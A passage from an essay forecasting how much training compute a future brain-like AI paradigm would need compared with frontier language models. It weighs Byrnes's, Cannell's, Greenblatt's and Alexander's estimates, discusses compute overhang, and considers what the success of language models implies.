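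His 2025 essay, *Foom & Doom 1*, gives a slightly lower estimate. It predicts that a new kind of AI will reach human level with a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a thousandth of that is about 2 × 10^22. One gaming card might be enough, but Byrnes expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, which would take about 40 days at 30% of their rated speed. The compute ratio against GPT-6 Astra would be 0.00002.

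In the essay, Byrnes again starts from the brain to argue that such an algorithm exists. He regards the cortex as one fairly uniform learning algorithm, made of about 100 million similar units. Its design has to fit into a small genome and has changed little since the ancestors we share with chimpanzees. Yet it was enough for people to invent farming and rockets, which evolution had not selected for. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack, and that developers are compensating with enormous amounts of compute and engineering.

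This is a fairly good argument that an algorithm that needs little compute is possible. It is much weaker evidence that people will find such an algorithm soon, or that their first working version will need little compute.

### The first version and the refined one

Byrnes's 75% estimate is about what a system would need three years after people widely know how to build one. The first system might need far more compute.

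How much more compute the first version would need depends on how fast researchers would improve it. If the compute requirement fell threefold a year, the rate usually quoted for language models, it would fall 27-fold in three years. At 16-fold a year, the median rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, it would fall about 4,000-fold in the same period. A refined system that took 2 × 10^22 FLOP could therefore have started as one that took between 5 × 10^23 and 8 × 10^25 FLOP. The top of that range is just short of near-frontier, at almost a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's training compute. Neither rate is for a brain-like algorithm, and the faster one includes gains from distilling stronger models.

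In 2025 Byrnes instead predicted that most of this refinement would happen before the first success. He expects researchers to speed up the algorithm while it is still unimpressive, because nobody would wait a year for a training run if a few months of programming could shorten it to weeks. That seems reasonable for a small team with only ten chips, but a company with a million chips has less reason to optimize the algorithm first.

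Byrnes's direct answer to the near-frontier claim is that tinkerers on a small cluster might find a method with a much better scaling law. But such a method would also be hard to notice in small experiments, because its advantage grows with compute, as the Transformer's did. If it starts to perform well only at 10^25 FLOP, it might look mediocre on ten chips and be overlooked. This wouldn't be a problem if ten chips were enough to reach human level, because the result would then be obvious.

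### Whether ordinary chips suit the algorithm

Jacob Cannell, who writes about the efficiency of brains and computers, accepts Byrnes's count of signals but not the comparison with a graphics card. Graphics chips reach their advertised speed only when they multiply large blocks of numbers, but each neuron connects to a tiny, irregular set of others. To run such a network as dense blocks, the chip would have to process at least ten times as many connections, most of them zeros, 100 times a second. Cannell puts the total at 10^17 FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's figure.

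Cannell also thinks memory would be a bottleneck. A chip running a single brain-sized model would have to fetch about one byte from memory for each operation, or 10^14 bytes a second. An RTX 4090 can fetch 10^12, so the model would need about 100 cards. A computer engineer in the same discussion counted one byte for each of 68 trillion synapses, or 68 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 850 H100s.

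Byrnes replies that all this assumes a copy of the brain's wiring, but the information in that wiring might compress a thousandfold. Cannell answers that compression increases computation, because a compact model has to use nearly all its parameters at every step, while a sparse one can look up only the relevant ones. On this view, the brain's many synapses save computation.

Byrnes tested that idea against GPT-3. If the language areas account for a tenth of the brain's 10^14 FLOP/s and a thought takes 0.3 seconds, one thought takes 3 × 10^12 operations. He estimated that GPT-3 needs a tenth of that to process one token and learn from it, so the brain does not seem to use less computation. His figure for GPT-3 is too low, since six operations for each of 175 billion parameters is about 10^12. With the corrected figure, GPT-3 still needs only about a third as many operations per token as the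 brain needs per thought, but this means little because nobody knows whether a token is comparable to a thought.

The dispute matters more for whether people could run such a system at home than for the compute ratio. The next table applies Byrnes's 20 years of learning to three estimates of the brain's compute.

| Estimate | FLOP/s | Training FLOP | Relative to GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's upper bound | 10^14 | 6 × 10^22 | 0.00007 |
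| Carlsmith's central figure | 10^15 | 6 × 10^23 | 0.0007 |
| Cannell's figure for dense arithmetic | 10^17 | 6 × 10^25 | 0.07 |

Even with Cannell's figure, the run would fall slightly short of near-frontier in 2026, and further short in later years. Cannell has suggested that training would take about 1,000 graphics chips, mainly for their memory. That is far too many for a basement, but Colossus 2 has the equivalent of more than 1,000 times that number.

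Cannell disagrees more with Yudkowsky. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* lists among Yudkowsky's premises that both software and hardware can still be improved enormously. If Cannell is right that brains are already close to efficient, a machine can't be much more efficient than a brain, but one that only matched a brain would still use little compute compared with a frontier training run.

### Whether weaker versions would come first

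In a comment on the 2025 essay, Ryan Greenblatt objects that somebody will have a worse version of the algorithm before anyone has the complete one. That version might need 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime to match top experts, yet already beat them at a few tasks. Developers would combine it with language models and run it on the data centres they already own. Greenblatt therefore expects somebody to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

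The first system would be close to the frontier by his estimates. He puts a lifetime's computation at roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and 1,000 times that is 3 × 10^26 FLOP, about a third of GPT-6 Astra's training compute.

Byrnes accepts that worse versions would come first but thinks hardly anyone would notice them. Language models become useful early because they imitate human writing. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as the Go program AlphaZero did by playing against itself, and would do nothing that language models couldn't until it was almost finished. He guesses that from that point superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years.

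Greenblatt doubts that a simple core implies quick development. He says a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet it took years of research to develop. Even Go programs took years to go from weak amateur to champion. He also sees no reason developers couldn't train a brain-like system on large amounts of human text, which would make it useful sooner. Byrnes thinks imitation would interfere with learning, because someone who automatically repeated whatever they heard in a similar situation would learn less than someone who stopped to ask what it meant.

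Another commenter argued that evolution keeps a change only if it helps straight away, so the brain's algorithm must consist of parts, perhaps 20 of them, that each helped when it was added. Researchers who found some of the parts should then have a partly working system. A third person replied that someone who copies the pieces of a finished steam engine in the wrong order may find that nothing moves until the last piece is in place. The evolutionary argument shows that a gradual route exists, but researchers might not follow it.

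Greenblatt's view requires a long series of efficiency gains between the first crude version and a refined one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which Byrnes published in February 2026, argues that language models haven't had such a series. Apart from the Transformer and the correction to Kaplan's scaling advice, Byrnes estimates that changes to the learning algorithm itself have improved efficiency by less than 10× since 2018. He checked this against nanochat, a small modern model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Nanochat costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000. One plausible breakdown of this 600-fold saving is 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from tuning the software to the chips, and 8× from better data.

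A brain-like system would depend much less on data, he adds, and small training runs would let researchers test improvements quickly. But his figures also allow for a first version that needs far more compute than later ones. He thinks tuning alone could make careless early code 20 times more efficient. Combined with a 5× gain from a better algorithm, that means the first version would need 100 times as much compute as the refined one, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP. This is still only 0.2% of GPT-6 Astra's total, so Greenblatt's conclusion requires a much less efficient first version than Byrnes's reading of history suggests.

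Better language models also give Byrnes's side some support, because they make it harder for a half-finished rival to look impressive, so it might stay obscure for longer. But investors are already funding alternatives without waiting for impressive results. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes researchers with billions of dollars to spend on alternatives to today's language models, and quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's view that AI is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". With that much money, researchers could soon move a promising idea from ten chips to many more.

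### How soon a new paradigm could arrive

Small groups can now afford experiments that use roughly as much compute as a human brain does in a lifetime. Greenblatt estimated in 2025 that such a run, at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, cost about $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. At the 2025 price, a startup could do 100 of these runs for $20 million, and one run of the size Byrnes expects would cost about $13,000.

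Greenblatt takes this as a reason to give AGI about a 20% chance within a decade even if progress with language models stalls. But developers would still need to find the missing idea. They have been training models of GPT-3's size since 2020, with plenty of compute by this standard, and none of those models came close to von Neumann's abilities.

Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something is likely to last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If the last advance came A years ago, the chance that the next one arrives within t years is

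t / (A + t)

The Transformer was nine years old, so the rule gave a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reached 25% after about five years. The rule uses no information about the research, so it is mostly useful for answering people who are sure that a new paradigm is decades away. Byrnes's guess in 2025 was 5 to 25 years.

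Alexander and Byrnes disagree about what would happen next. It took five years to get from the Transformer to ChatGPT, and Alexander attributes most of that time to scaling up. He argues that developers have now built the data centres, so they could quickly give a new method enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain. He also expects them to ignore new paradigms while language models keep improving. If progress stopped, he thinks they would try the proposals they already had and continue scaling from the same point.

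This would mean the first transformative system uses close to the most compute available, if the leading companies find the method or learn of it before it works on a small scale. But if those companies ignore alternatives while scaling works, they leave the search to everyone else, as Byrnes predicts.

### Compute overhang

If a method that needed little compute did appear, people would already have many chips that they had bought for other uses. Forecasters call this a compute overhang, meaning that the existing stock of compute is much larger than a newly discovered method needs.

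Suppose a small team trains a human-level system with 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Colossus 2 could then train a successor with 400,000 times as much compute in 100 days. The same site could instead run almost nine million copies of the original system at Byrnes's figure of 10^14 FLOP/s per copy, or about 9,000 at Cannell's figure of 10^17 FLOP/s. Byrnes expects the world to have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies.

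If a developer's compute grew fivefold a year and its first system had used all of it, the developer would need about 17 months to train a system ten times as large. With an overhang, it could start on a successor thousands of times as large once it had learned the method, adapted it to run on many chips and taken those chips away from other work. Nobody knows how much a brain-like algorithm would gain from the extra compute. Greenblatt guesses from the history of Go programs that going from a skilled human level to far beyond the best human would take 30 to 300 times as much compute, which is a tiny part of the overhang in this example.

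The second system might therefore have the largest effect. The first could belong to a university group and have a ratio of 0.00002, and a company with its own data centre could build a near-frontier successor within months. Secrecy would delay this, but the small team would have a strong incentive to get more chips, through rental or a sale.

Some people have cited the overhang as a reason to build AGI early. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested in 2023 that building it sooner would leave a smaller overhang and so make the transition slower. Byrnes thinks this argument is weak if a gaming card is enough, because the overhang is already huge and a few more years of chip production would hardly change it.

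### What the success of language models shows

In 2025 Byrnes expected language models to remain aids to productivity, comparable to code editors, and never to become autonomous researchers. That looks much too pessimistic after METR's findings at Anthropic and the mathematical proofs of 2026. One of his own examples has also aged badly. To show that a simple idea can stay hidden despite a large reward, he pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, which had a $1 million prize and might, for all anyone knew, have a short proof. Seventeen months later, Alpöge proved it with the help of a language model. (The 17.4 million lines of the formal proof don't rule out a short one, since formal proofs spell out every step.)

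Neither development meets Byrnes's test, which was for an AI to found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. An older doubt about scaling is also still open. In a 2021 discussion with Ngo about whether GPT-3 supported the case for scaling, Yudkowsky called it some evidence, but not enough to convince him that a GPT with 3 × 10^14 parameters, trained on 10^13 samples, would perform like a human. If a sample is a token, that run would take 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP, 19 times as much as GPT-6 Astra. Nobody has tried it, and today's models owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning.

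The success of a method that uses a lot of compute is not evidence that a method using far less is impossible. Rob Bensinger made a similar point in a 2021 discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. Whether some reachable algorithm can do science at a human level without much compute is a fact about the physical world, and observing that most innovations are small doesn't settle it. People still learn from far less text than language models do, and nobody has explained how.

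Language models have changed the likely order of events. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, while Byrnes's range for a new paradigm begins in 2030. Lindy's law implies only a 10% chance of an advance as large as the Transformer in the next year. If these forecasts are even roughly right, the first transformative system will probably descend from today's language models, and a brain-like one will come later, perhaps because language models helped to invent it. Byrnes considered that possibility and said he might not care, since his concern is what happens after the invention, but the order matters greatly for the compute ratio of the first system.
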